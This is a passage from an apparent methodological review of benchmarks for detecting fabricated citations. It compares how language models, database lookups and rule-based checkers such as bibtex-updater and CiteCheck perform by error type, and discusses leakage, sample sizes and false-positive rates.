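The classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the more common class. Kim and colleagues treat a gain of less than five percentage points as negligible, but this 4.6-point gain is about three times its standard error, so the features probably carry some information, though not much. The presence of a DOI had the most weight.

However, this test can miss clues that expose only one type of bad reference. Bad references make up 54.2% of the set, so flagging everything gives a baseline accuracy of 54.2%. This already gets every bad reference right, so the classifier can beat it only by recognising valid ones. A feature that exposed every reference of one bad type and no others would not raise accuracy above the baseline. For example, the year alone identifies every reference with a future date. That is intended for this type, but an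 unintended clue could go unnoticed in the same way. It would be better to test each type separately against an equal number of valid references, so that guessing gives 50%.

Eight summary features also cannot reveal patterns in the text. HALLMARK builds false DOIs from 20 nonexistent prefixes and four styles of ending. The variety is meant to prevent an obvious pattern, but a developer with the public set could still list the 20 prefixes and flag them without looking anything up.

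The fabrications in Khajavi and colleagues' paper show a more obvious trace. Both printed examples have identifiers in a format arXiv has never used, such as astro-ph/1602.8745. arXiv dropped the subject prefix from new numbers in 2007 and has used five digits after the point since 2015. If many of the 326 fabrications share this fault, a checker could catch them by format alone. Each invented title also had to contain a made-up name, which could be another clue.

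### Overlap, links and planted markers

A split should keep the references used to develop a checker apart from those used to test it. With corrupted references, it must also keep each original paper and its corrupted versions in the same set. HALLMARK's two main public sets meet this standard almost completely. No bad reference in either set comes from a paper that is a valid reference in the other, but two papers have corrupted versions in both.

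In the hidden set, whose labels Kim and colleagues withhold, 109 of the 244 bad references are altered versions of papers that appear as valid references in the public sets. A developer could exploit this overlap by flagging any reference that closely resembles a public valid one but differs from it. This rule might catch up to 45% of the hidden bad references without consulting a database. The stress set has the same weakness, since 68 of its 121 bad references are based on public valid ones. Kim and colleagues say that results on these two sets measure how a checker handles new changes to partly familiar papers.

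Shi and colleagues use the same verified references as the valid class and as the source of corruptions. This can pair a correct reference with a corrupted version of it, which is useful for testing a checker that checks each reference independently. Their own checker, however, stores the references it has verified and immediately accepts a new one that is similar enough. It might therefore accept a reference whose title differs slightly from a stored one, so the result could depend on which version it checks first. The effect cannot have been large, since the checker missed only 72 of the 2,500 fakes.

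Links can be another shortcut, because a checker could test whether the link works and ignore the rest of the reference. Kim and colleagues therefore hide the link field from every checker. For a time, one of their scripts skipped this step and exposed links in a few runs. In the worst case among their main results, it exposed the links of seven of 1,119 references, too few to change the false-positive rate by a full percentage point. They now remove the field when they first load an entry.

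Kim and colleagues also planted unique marker strings in the data. A model that reproduces one must have seen the benchmark during training. No model did, but this is weak evidence that the models had not seen it, because they were asked only for a verdict and a short reason and had little reason to repeat a marker. The markers also cannot show whether a model has memorised the underlying papers. The valid references are public DBLP records, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a model is judging such a record well or remembering it.

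### Checkers developed with their benchmark

A team that builds both a checker and a benchmark tends to think of the same errors for both. The checker then has a rule for each corruption in the benchmark, and neither covers the errors the team overlooked.

HALLMARK was developed alongside bibtex-updater, and some of its corruption rules produce errors that the preliminary filter checks for. One rule inserts names such as "John Doe", and another sets the year in the future. Kim and colleagues estimate that the filter adds about 5 percentage points to detection overall and 18 on the easiest types. They apply it to the database tools and the cascade but not to the language models.

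They disclose the bias, list bibtex-updater and the cascades built on it separately, leave them out of the ranking, and call their results an upper bound. This prevents a misleading claim of first place, but "upper bound" is too strong. On the ChatGPT citations, which they did not write, bibtex-updater's recall was 93%, compared with 82% on the development set. Developing a tool and a benchmark together makes the tool's score suspect, but it doesn't show whether the score would fall elsewhere, or by how much.

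The language models in the comparison also had some help from their prompt, which lists and briefly defines all fourteen types of bad reference. A checker in ordinary use would not have such a list.

Li and colleagues have a harder problem because some of their labels depend on the databases that CiteTracer queries. For instance, a reference with invented page numbers counts as hallucinated or as "potential" depending on whether one of those databases records the real ones. References with an invented minor field make up 346 of the 2,450. CiteTracer gave the right code to 99.4% of those labelled "potential", and GPT-5.5 to 3.9%. Much of that gap may arise because a chatbot has no direct way of knowing what these databases contain.

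The scoring guide for Khajavi and colleagues' checker describes minor errors as altered author names, slightly wrong years, small title changes and small identifier errors. This description closely matches the prompt used to create the errors. Khajavi and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues each rank their own checker first on their own benchmark. These results may be right, but they are weaker evidence than the same scores on someone else's benchmark would be.

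The simplest remedy is for an outside team to write the corruption rules after the developers have stopped changing their checker. A version that takes less work is to map the existing sets' labels to a common scheme and run each of the four teams' checkers on the other three teams' references.

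## Controlled experiments: how the type of corruption changes recall

With a constructed test set, testers can also measure recall for each kind of error, and it varies widely. GPT-5.1 caught every invented DOI in HALLMARK's development set, but only 45% of the references that pair a real title with another paper's authors.

### Recall by error type in HALLMARK

Most language models easily catch crude errors. Kim and colleagues had twelve models check references from memory, and most caught at least 90% of both invented venues and placeholder authors such as "John Doe". The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash (51% of invented venues and 46% of placeholder authors), Gemini 2.5 Pro (57% and 80%) and Llama 4 Maverick (95% and 61%).

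Two types of corruption are hard for nearly all of the models: swapped authors, where the title is real but the authors belong to another paper, and near-miss titles, which are wrong by a word or two. Kim and colleagues found a median recall across models of 52% for swapped authors and 67% for near-miss titles, compared with at least 81% for every other main type. GPT-5.1's recall was 45% and 58%, respectively. To notice either error, a model has to remember the paper's record exactly, whereas an author named "John Doe" looks wrong even to someone who has never heard of the paper.

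Even the 52% makes the models look better than they are, because many of them also flag a large share of valid references.

| Model | Wrong venues flagged | Swapped authors flagged | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 94% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 82% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 43% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 69% | 35% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 11% | 5% |
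| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 45% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 66% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91% | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 85% | 52% | 55% |

Nine of the twelve models flagged references with swapped authors at a rate within ten percentage points of their rate for valid references. Qwen3-VL flagged 52% of the references with swapped authors, slightly below its rate for valid references, so this result is no evidence that it can recognise the error. The two Claude models clearly can, and GPT-5.4 can to a lesser degree. Recall for a single error type should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate, as overall recall should.

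HALLMARK's difficulty tiers rank citations by how much work a person would need to do to check them, so they don't predict these results. GPT-5.1 caught 100% of the easy tier, 75% of the medium and 83% of the hard. Wholly invented papers are in the hard tier because a person must search several sources before concluding that a paper doesn't exist, but a model often flags such a paper because it is unfamiliar.

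DOI lookup performed very differently, detecting 57% of the easy corrupted references, 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones. It flagged only 3% of swapped author lists and none of the preprints cited as published papers, whose DOIs work. Part of the 57% comes from the filter that Kim and colleagues run first. Without that filter, DOI lookup detects only invented DOIs.

Tools that search by title can also miss a false reference with a real title. *Hallucination Detector* examines the six fabrications that its lookup tool passed as verified, and all six had titles that matched a real paper's almost perfectly. In two of them, the tool had failed to extract any authors, so its scoring rule used the title score in place of the author score and counted the title match twice.

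### The same checker, a different mix

Because overall recall is a weighted average of these rates, it depends heavily on the mix of errors. Take a test with only two types, invented DOIs and swapped authors. If 90% of the bad references have invented DOIs, GPT-5.1's recall is

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.448 = 0.94.

With equal numbers of each, it is

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.448 = 0.72.

The same model's reported recall would be 22 points higher in a paper that used the first test than in one that used the second.

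The mix of corruption types can also change which checker ranks first. Llama 4 Maverick is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at spotting invented venues and worse at spotting placeholder authors. On a test with 80% invented venues and 20% placeholder authors, Llama would have the higher recall, at 88% to Gemini's 62%. If the shares were reversed, Gemini would lead by 76% to 68%.

Real collections differ this much in their mix of errors. *CiteAnchor* (2026) examined 423 bad citations from the real-world set by Shi and colleagues and traced 252 to a real work. Of those 252, 73% had only the authors wrong and 3% had only the title wrong. Title-only errors therefore make up about 2% of the 423, compared with 40% of the same team's generated fakes. GPTZero's equal recall on the two sets is weaker evidence that they are alike, because different mixes can easily produce the same average recall.

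Fabricated citations from accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers have another mix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Samar Ansari classified 100 of them by hand and found that 66% were total fabrications and 27% were partly corrupted. The mix probably differs because Shi and colleagues counted any wrong key field, while the NeurIPS list came from a search for fabricated citations.

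Ansari also found that every one of the 100 had more than one thing wrong with it. Most corrupted references in benchmarks have a single fault. Kim and colleagues counted the wrong fields in HALLMARK's public sets and found several in 79% of the real-world fabrications but in only 13% of the references they had corrupted by rule. They then compared recall on the two kinds:

| Checker | One wrong field | Several wrong fields |
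|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 88% | 95% |
| Cascade of bibtex-updater and GPT-5.4 | 95% | 95% |

If 13% of bad references had several faults, these rates would give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a recall of 89% and bibtex-updater 78%. If 79% did, bibtex-updater would have a recall of 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 94%. A benchmark that corrupts only one field per reference therefore probably understates how well a rule-based checker finds complete fabrications.

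If papers report recall for each type of corruption, a reader can correct for different mixes of corruption types by applying the same weights to every checker. This works only if the types match across papers, and they often don't. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes that studies check anywhere from three to more than seven fields and define a hallucination in several incompatible ways.

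### Results by field

Li and colleagues changed one field at a time, so their results show which fields each system checks well. The table gives the share of errors that each system both flagged and assigned to the right field, a stricter test than flagging alone.

| Wrong field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 90.5% | 75.0% | 19.5% | 100% |
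| Authors | 88.9% | 54.5% | 25.8% | 99.0% |
| Venue | 92.4% | 94.9% | 53.3% | 99.5% |
| Year | 98.5% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 95.4% |
| Identifier | 98.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Pages, volume, publisher or location | 94.0% | 89.8% | 19.3% | 100% |

Titles and authors are again among the weakest fields for the chatbots. CiteTracer has its lowest rate on the year, where GPT-5.5 does better.

Claude Opus 4.7 caught 94% of swapped authors in HALLMARK but only 54.5% of author errors in Li and colleagues' items. The difference in how the references were corrupted probably explains much of the gap. HALLMARK replaces the entire author list, while many of Li and colleagues' items add or drop a single name. Both count as "author errors", but someone who knows the paper would notice a replaced list at once and could easily overlook one added or missing name.

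The input format also changes how recall varies by type of corruption. When GPT-5.5 had to read the references from a PDF, its recall fell from 90.5% to 72.2% for title errors and from 88.9% to 77.2% for author errors, but only from 98.5% to 96.4% for identifier errors. A result for title errors may therefore partly reflect how well a system reads PDFs.

Shi and colleagues created their errors by field but publish only totals. GPTZero caught 1,809 of their 2,500 generated fakes, of which 1,000 had author errors and 1,500 had errors in the title or other fields. Its recall on author errors could be anywhere from 31% (309 of 1,000), if it caught all the other fakes, to 100%, if it missed only other fakes. Li and colleagues' test suggests the lower end, since GPTZero identified 34.5% of their author errors. However, that test used PDFs and required GPTZero to name the wrong field.

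### Why minor errors are harder than fabrications

The size of an error matters as well as its location. Khajavi and colleagues report F1 scores for their checker, CiteCheck, on each of their three labels: 98.3 for fabricated references, 86.1 for exact ones and 81.7 for minor errors.

It mislabelled about 88 of the 792 test references. At most about nine of these mistakes can involve the fabricated label, so the other 79 or so, nine in ten, must be mix-ups between the exact and minor-error labels.

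A checker usually finds no matching record for an invented work, or finds one that is obviously different. If a reference has only a minor error, the checker finds the right record and then has to decide whether a small difference, such as a changed initial or a year that is off by one, is an error.

CiteCheck's scoring guide gives 8 or 9 to acceptable variation and 6 or 7 to a small error, such as a year off by one or two. The cut-off between exact and minor is 7.25, so a single point can decide the label. Some of the 79 disagreements may also be faults in the benchmark, because its rules allowed a harmless added initial to count as a minor error.

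Checkers can also confuse minor errors with fabrications. An invented reference sometimes links to a real but unrelated paper, and the model that compares the two tends to give the matching link too much weight. Without the second model that reviews such matches, CiteCheck's F1 falls by 5 points for fabrications and by 6 for minor errors, compared with 2 for exact references.

Models show much the same pattern without any lookup. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the references from memory, it scored 82.1 for fabrications, 65.7 for exact references and 58.2 for minor errors. A benchmark with only valid references and complete fabrications would not test the distinction that is hardest for these systems.

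### Rule-based, model-written and adversarial items

Recall also depends on how the benchmark's makers produced the bad references. Kim and colleagues report these rates for three models:

| Method | References | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based changes | 410 | 85% | 94% | 87% |
| Written by a language model | 90 | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Adversarial | 60 | 100% | 100% | 92% |

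GPT-5.1 wrote most of the model-written references, but its recall was 19 points lower on them than on the rule-based changes, which suggests that it does not recognise its own work. It may be more likely to accept references it wrote, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because recall also fell by 22 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 14 for Qwen3-235B.

Kim and colleagues suggest that model-written references are harder to detect. A language model writes all the fields to fit together, whereas a rule that replaces one field can leave an obvious mismatch. This is plausible, but the two groups also contain different types of error, which could also explain the difference in recall.

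The published counts show that corruption type plays some part. GPT-5.1 missed 99 bad references, including 31 that were model-written. Swapped authors, near-miss titles, wrong venues and preprints cited as published account for 74 of the 99, leaving 25 for all other types. At least six of the 31 model-written misses must therefore belong to those four types, even though the generation prompts didn't ask for any of them. For instance, an "invented" paper whose title turned out to be real might have been classified as a swapped-author item. A fair comparison would match the two groups by type.

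Wrong labels that HALLMARK's audit missed could also explain some of the gap. But for GPT-5.1's recall to reach 85%, about 20 of the 90 model-written items would have to be real papers that it passed, and the audit is unlikely to have missed that many.

The perfect scores on adversarial items are less impressive than they sound. Kim and colleagues describe these items as hand-made to evade detection, but add in a note to their results that they are template-based. Some attach a false title and authors to a real DOI, and others combine plausible fields into a paper that doesn't exist. Models are good at catching both. Catching 60 out of 60 supports a recall of at least 95% on items like these, but it is little evidence of how well a checker would catch forgeries designed to exploit its weaknesses.

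Overall recall depends on the mix of corruption methods as well as the mix of types. GPT-5.1 caught 81% of the 500 rule-based and model-written references. If the set had 410 model-written references and 90 rule-based ones, the same recall for each method would give an overall recall of 69%.

### What 30 references per type can show

Most types in HALLMARK's development set have between 26 and 76 references, and with 30, a measured recall of 90% has an interval of 74% to 98%. Comparing two checkers is harder, because both rates are uncertain. When recall is near 50%, the smallest gap that a test with n references per checker will detect four times out of five is about

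2.8 × √(0.5 / n).

| References of one type | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
|---|---|
| 30 | 36 points |
| 67 (HALLMARK's swapped authors) | 24 points |
| 200 (Li and colleagues' title errors) | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |

Most gaps between checkers on a single HALLMARK type are therefore unreliable. On swapped authors, Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.1 (94% to 45%) is large enough to trust, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 (94% to 82%) is too small. The difference between GPT-5.1's rates on swapped authors (45%) and near-miss titles (58%) could also easily be due to chance.

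The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because it treats the checkers as if they had judged separate samples. Since they judge the same references, a paired test can ignore those on which they agree. If, out of 30 references, one checker catches six that the other misses, and the other catches none that the first misses, the 20-point difference is significant at the 5% level.

Comparing many models on many types can also produce false differences. Twelve models form 66 pairs, which makes 726 comparisons across HALLMARK's eleven main types. Even if all the models were equally good, about 36 of these comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. Kim and colleagues therefore advise using their results by type to diagnose a checker's weaknesses, not to rank checkers. To detect gaps of 10 points on each of the fourteen types, a benchmark would need about 5,600 bad references, more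 than nine times as many as in HALLMARK's development set.

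## Controlled experiments: what web search and database lookups change

A model that can look up a reference doesn't need to remember its exact title and authors, so lookups should help most where memory is weakest. Two experiments tested this. In one, web search improved every score. In the other, lookups raised recall to almost 100%, but the models flagged nearly half of the valid references.

### Three models with and without web search

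Khajavi and colleagues had three models label the same 792 physics references as exact, minor error or fabricated, once from memory and once with a web search tool. The table gives the F1 score for each label, and the last row shows the team's own checker, CiteCheck.

| Checker | Web search | Exact | Minor error | Fabricated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 62.7 |
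| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 55.6 | 45.8 | 63.9 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 75.0 | 70.1 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| CiteCheck | Yes | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.7 |

Search helped the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most, raising its macro-F1 by 23 points, almost to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 gained 17 points on exact references but only 4 on fabrications, perhaps because it could already recognise most fabrications and mainly needed search to confirm real works.

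Search also helped more than examples did. Adding 27 labelled references to the prompt raised macro-F1 by 5 to 7 points without search and by 1 to 4 points with it. The best of these combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search and examples, reached 82.9.

### Finding the record before judging the reference

CiteCheck separates the search from the judgment. It looks for a matching record in this order:

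1. If the reference has an arXiv number, it fetches that record.
2. It searches Crossref, then Semantic Scholar, then OpenAlex for the title.
3. If none of these returns a good enough match, GPT-5.4 searches the web.

The program ignores punctuation and capitalization, then measures title similarity with the same edit-distance formula as Abbonato's checker. It rejects any candidate below a minimum similarity. It uses the year only to rank candidates within a database, so a wrong year does not stop it from finding the right paper.

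Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with the record and gives a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 7.25 or more count as exact, scores below 1.25 as fabricated, and scores in between as minor errors. Khajavi and colleagues found these cut-offs by trying every pair, in steps of 0.25, on their tuning references.

A reference might have the right title but the wrong year and arXiv number. The number may lead to an unrelated paper, but a title search can still find the right one. Comparing the reference with that paper then shows two small differences, which score 6 or 7 under the scoring guide, so the label is "minor error".

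A search for a fabricated reference often returns a candidate record too. Of the benchmark's 982 references, 326 are fabrications, but the search found nothing for only 195. It therefore returned a record for at least 131 fabrications, and the checker had to reject each record by comparing it with the reference. A checker that accepted any search result as proof of existence would have passed all of these fabrications.

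Removing the web search step lowers CiteCheck's macro-F1 from 88.7 to 81.7, which is about what Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores with an ordinary search tool. Khajavi and colleagues point out that they never compared databases with web search while keeping the comparison step the same. CiteCheck also had tuned cut-offs, which the other models lacked. The experiment therefore shows that the whole system works better than a model with a search tool, but not how much the databases contribute.

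### Higher recall and more false flags

Kim and colleagues tested lookups on HALLMARK's development set in two ways. In the first, GPT-5.1 could resolve a DOI or search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. In the second, the only tool was bibtex-updater, their rule-based program. The models could make up to five calls per reference or answer without making any.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
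|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 97% | 48% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 98% | 47% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 78% | 13% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99% | 43% | 0.84 |

(Both Claude rows use the model as it was in May 2026. The September version, which earlier sections used, had higher recall and slightly more false flags from memory.)

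GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references even without lookups, so lookups can account for only six or seven points of its false-positive rate. The increase is much clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate more than tripled with lookups.

F1 rose for both models with lookups, so lookups would have looked like a plain improvement if Kim and colleagues had published only F1. But if 2% of references were bad, lookups would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision from about 11% to 4.5%.

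### Three rules for the same lookups

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the models tend to treat one empty search result as proof of fabrication. To test how much such a rule matters, they ran an experiment without language models. They searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of every reference in the development set and counted a database as confirming the work if it returned a title at least 85% similar. They then applied three rules to the same search results.

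| Rule | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 73% | 84% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 20% | 42% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 5% | 25% |

Suppose a real conference paper has records in OpenAlex and arXiv but not in Crossref. The first rule flags it because Crossref has no record. The majority rule passes it because two of the three databases have it, and the consensus rule passes it too. If only arXiv had the paper, the majority rule would also flag it, but the consensus rule would still pass it.

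The differences between the rules' rates show how many databases held each title:

| Databases with the title | Valid references | Bad references |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 16.5% |
| Two | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| One | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| None | 4.9% | 25.1% |

The first rule does so badly because more than half of the valid references are missing from exactly one database. The two columns are also fairly similar because many of HALLMARK's bad references keep a real title and change something else, so no rule that only counts title matches can separate the two classes well.

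Adding databases would make the first rule worse. If each database held 80% of real works and their gaps were independent, the first rule would flag 49% of valid references with three databases and 59% with four. The consensus rule would flag 0.8% with three and 0.2% with four. In practice the gaps overlap, so the consensus rule would improve less than this.

The experiment shows that the rule matters, but it doesn't show that the models followed the strict rule. With these databases, GPT-5.1 flagged 48% of valid references, below the 73% that the strict rule produces. Kim and colleagues therefore advise relying only on how the three rules rank, not on the exact rates.

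The explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 less well, because its only tool was bibtex-updater, which combines the databases itself. On its own, that program flagged or abstained on 75 of the 513 valid references, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the program, flagged about 221. If the program gave the same results in both runs, the model flagged at least 146 valid references that the program had passed. Otherwise, the program returned different results during the model's run, perhaps because some lookups failed.

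How the model receives the evidence also affects its results. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on every reference and put its output in GPT-5.1's prompt, the model flagged 14% of valid references, compared with 47% when it had the program as an optional tool. Its recall was also lower, at 84% instead of 98%.

### Looking for contradictions

The consensus rule produces few false flags but misses three-quarters of the bad references. If a reference combines a real title with another paper's authors, all three databases may contain the title, so the rule accepts the reference. A checker can catch this error by also flagging references that contradict the record it finds.

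Bibtex-updater scores each candidate record by title similarity (70% of the score) and overlap between the author lists (30%), then compares the best match with the reference field by field. It flags 5.1% of valid references, about the same as the consensus rule, but its recall is 82%, compared with 25% for the consensus rule. It catches 98% of swapped authors and 88% of near-miss titles, but only 45% of wrong venues, because it often abstains on them.

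This comparison does not isolate the effect of contradiction checks, because bibtex-updater searches different databases and its results include the preliminary filter for obvious errors. The filter adds only about five points of recall, though, so it cannot explain most of the 57-point difference.

### What the model adds to the cascade

On the development set, bibtex-updater, the first stage of Kim and colleagues' cascade, flagged 384 references, passed 498 and sent the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had lookup tools. The model flagged 151, passed two and left 84 unresolved. If unresolved references count as flags, the cascade has a recall of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

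The model contributed almost nothing to the apparent success of combining it with rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only two of the 237 uncertain references, so a program that flagged all of them without consulting a model would have given the same verdict on the other 235. The published rates imply that at least 216 of the 237 were bad, so flagging them all would have been right at least 91% of the time.

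Using GPT-5.1 for the second stage made the result slightly worse. The model reached a verdict on all 237 references and passed 11, at least 10 of which were bad.

Nearly all of the 84 unresolved references were bad, so if a conference let them through unchecked, the cascade's recall would be about 85%.

The second stage would matter more where the databases are weaker. In the biomedical test, bibtex-updater abstained on 71% of valid references, so flagging every uncertain reference would wrongly accuse most authors. The result there would depend on whether the model could confirm real works. The development set barely tests this, because at most 21 of its valid references reached the second stage.

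Kim and colleagues call the cascade's result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's error types. A first stage built by another team might leave more cases uncertain or make more mistakes that never reach the model. Kim and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

Two other systems also respond to an empty search by looking further. Li and colleagues' checker searches one source after another, stopping once the evidence supports a "real" verdict. It labeled 3.3% of real references hallucinated when it read BibTeX files. Shi and colleagues' checker passes a reference if stored records or web pages confirm it, and turns to scholarly sources only if they don't. It flagged 5.2% of valid references in the real-world set. Both results come from the developers' own benchmarks, but they show that a checker can use lookups heavily without flagging nearly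 half of the valid references.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The results of Khajavi and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because F1 rose in both studies. Only Kim and colleagues published a false-positive rate, which increased.

The valid references also differ. Each one in Khajavi and colleagues' benchmark has a working link, usually to arXiv, so a model with web search can open the right page directly. Kim and colleagues hide the links, and more than half of their valid references have no DOI. Their models had to search by title in databases that each lack many of the papers.

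The tasks also differ in their labels. A three-label task gives a model credit for distinguishing a real paper cited with the wrong year from an invented one, and a retrieved record helps it do this. HALLMARK uses two labels, so a model gets no credit for this distinction.

The instructions probably don't explain the difference. Khajavi and colleagues told their models to treat anything they could not verify as fabricated. Kim and colleagues' two prompts were less strict. In the prompt for the three databases, they told the model to gather evidence before deciding. In the prompt for bibtex-updater, they told it that results such as "not found" suggest a fabrication, but that it should use its own judgment if the tool seemed wrong.

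A second test by Kim and colleagues gives the best evidence that results depend on which references are checked. They gave GPT-5.1 the same bibtex-updater tool and had it check the journal articles that ChatGPT had cited in Walters and Wilder's study. From memory, the model flagged 28.5% of the valid articles. With the tool, it flagged 4.5% of the valid articles on which it gave a verdict, and its recall was 97.5%. The same model and tool had flagged 47% of valid references in HALLMARK's development set.

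Kim and colleagues suggest that the databases cover these articles well, so the tool rarely returns an ambiguous partial match. But this run also had authenticated access to two of the databases, which makes lookups more reliable and may explain part of the improvement.

### How many valid references CiteCheck flagged

Khajavi and colleagues' published scores are enough to give a range for CiteCheck's false-positive rate. As calculated earlier, it made about 88 mistakes on the test set, of which at least 79 or so were mix-ups between exact references and minor errors. The number of mistakes involving the exact label, E, is therefore between about 79 and 88. If TP is the number of valid references that it correctly labelled exact,

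F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E) = 0.861.

This gives a TP of about 245 to 273. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the whole benchmark, it contains about 287 valid references, so CiteCheck wrongly labelled 14 to 42 of them, a false-positive rate of 5% to 15% when both "minor error" and "fabricated" count as flags. A slightly different mix would move both ends of the range by a few percentage points.

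The same approach gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false-flag rate of roughly 24% to 47% from memory and 12% to 33% with web search. Search likely reduced its false flags, but the ranges overlap, so the published scores aren't enough to confirm it. They also don't show which valid references the models flagged, or whether theses and reports fared worse than arXiv papers. A table of true and predicted labels would settle whether search reduced false flags, and a breakdown by source type would settle whether theses and reports fared worse.

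### Fabricated works that appear in indexes

Lookups rely on invented works leaving no trace, but once a fabricated reference has been published, other authors may copy it, and a web search can then find the title in several reference lists. The wrong AugMix title that Xu and colleagues found in 16 papers shows that such copying happens. Li and colleagues write that search engines return fabricated entries, but they give no figures for how often this misleads a checker.

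Benchmarks made by corrupting references are poorly suited to measuring this risk. Khajavi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate the fabricated references for their benchmark, so no earlier paper should cite them. A better test would use fabricated references from published papers and compare recall on those that other papers have copied with recall on those that appear in only one paper.

The risk is greatest for checkers that pass a reference as soon as one source confirms it. A copied entry may match the fabricated reference in every field, so checking for contradictions would not help. The systems from Li and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues also store the references they have verified, so one mistaken pass could lead to more. A checker could guard against this by accepting only a publisher's record, a library record or the work itself as confirmation, and ignoring pages that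 merely cite the work.

### A pilot with newer models

The experiments above used models from 2025 and early 2026. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, Ali and Elawady (2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5, through their ordinary chat interfaces. They took 100 citations from student dissertations and seeded them with ten invented works and ten references with corrupted metadata. They prompted the models to resolve any DOI or link, search five scholarly sources for the title while allowing for typos and translations, and then compare the fields.

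Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented works and several of the corrupted references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged all but one of the invented works, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication.

Ali and Elawady conclude that free chat interfaces can achieve high recall, but ten items are too few to establish this. Even detecting all ten would only support a recall of at least 74%. They also do not report how many of the 80 unaltered citations the models flagged, so the pilot cannot show whether newer models avoid the false flags that Kim and colleagues found. Even zero flags among the 80 would only support a false-positive rate below 3.7%.

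## Tests on fabricated references found in real texts

The experiments above relied mostly on bad references that researchers made for testing. Several teams have also tested checkers on fabrications from chatbot answers, conference submissions and published papers. These references contain the errors that language models make, in their natural combinations, and no developer wrote them with a checker in mind.

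### What confirmed fabrications can measure

A test set that contains only confirmed fabrications cannot measure how often a checker flags real references, and some faults raise a checker's score on it. A checker that misreads a reference or gets no response from its database will often flag the reference, and every flag on such a set counts as correct.

The way researchers found the fabrications also affects a checker's measured recall. Suppose 1,000 fabricated references are in circulation, 700 with invented titles and 300 with real ones. A detector that catches 90% of the invented titles and 20% of the real ones will find 690 references, which become the test set. A second checker that catches 95% of the invented titles and 10% of the real ones has a true recall of 69.5%. On the test set it scores about 88%, because the set contains few fabrications with real titles, which both programs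 tend to miss.

Researchers can avoid this bias by checking every reference in a sample by hand, as Walters and Wilder did with ChatGPT's citations and Badalova and Mayr (*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026) did with three whole documents. The table lists the main authentic sets.

| Tested by | How the bad references came to light | Valid | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT citations | Walters and Wilder looked up every citation | 172 | 169 |
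| Kim and colleagues, items within HALLMARK | Published audits and other incidents | None from the same papers | 108 |
| Li and colleagues | Conference chairs rejected the papers | 0 | 957 |
| Shi and colleagues | The team checked references sampled from papers | 2,889 | 467 |
| *Hallucination Detector* | GPTZero's checker flagged them, then its staff confirmed them | 0 | 100 |
| Badalova and Mayr | The team checked three documents | 71 | 33 |

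### ChatGPT's citations from 2023

Walters and Wilder's hand-checked citations are still useful as test items, although the fabrication rates they reported are for obsolete models. The citations are useful because their labels come from outside the team that built the benchmark and their topics range from the humanities to the natural sciences.

Of the 169 bad references that Kim and colleagues took from this collection, 139 are wholly invented works. The others cite a real article with the wrong title (13), authors (12) or journal (5). Overall recall on this set therefore mostly measures how well a checker spots invented works.

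| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | Invented works caught | Wrong authors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.0% | 2.9% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 96% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | 28.5% | 96% | 25% |
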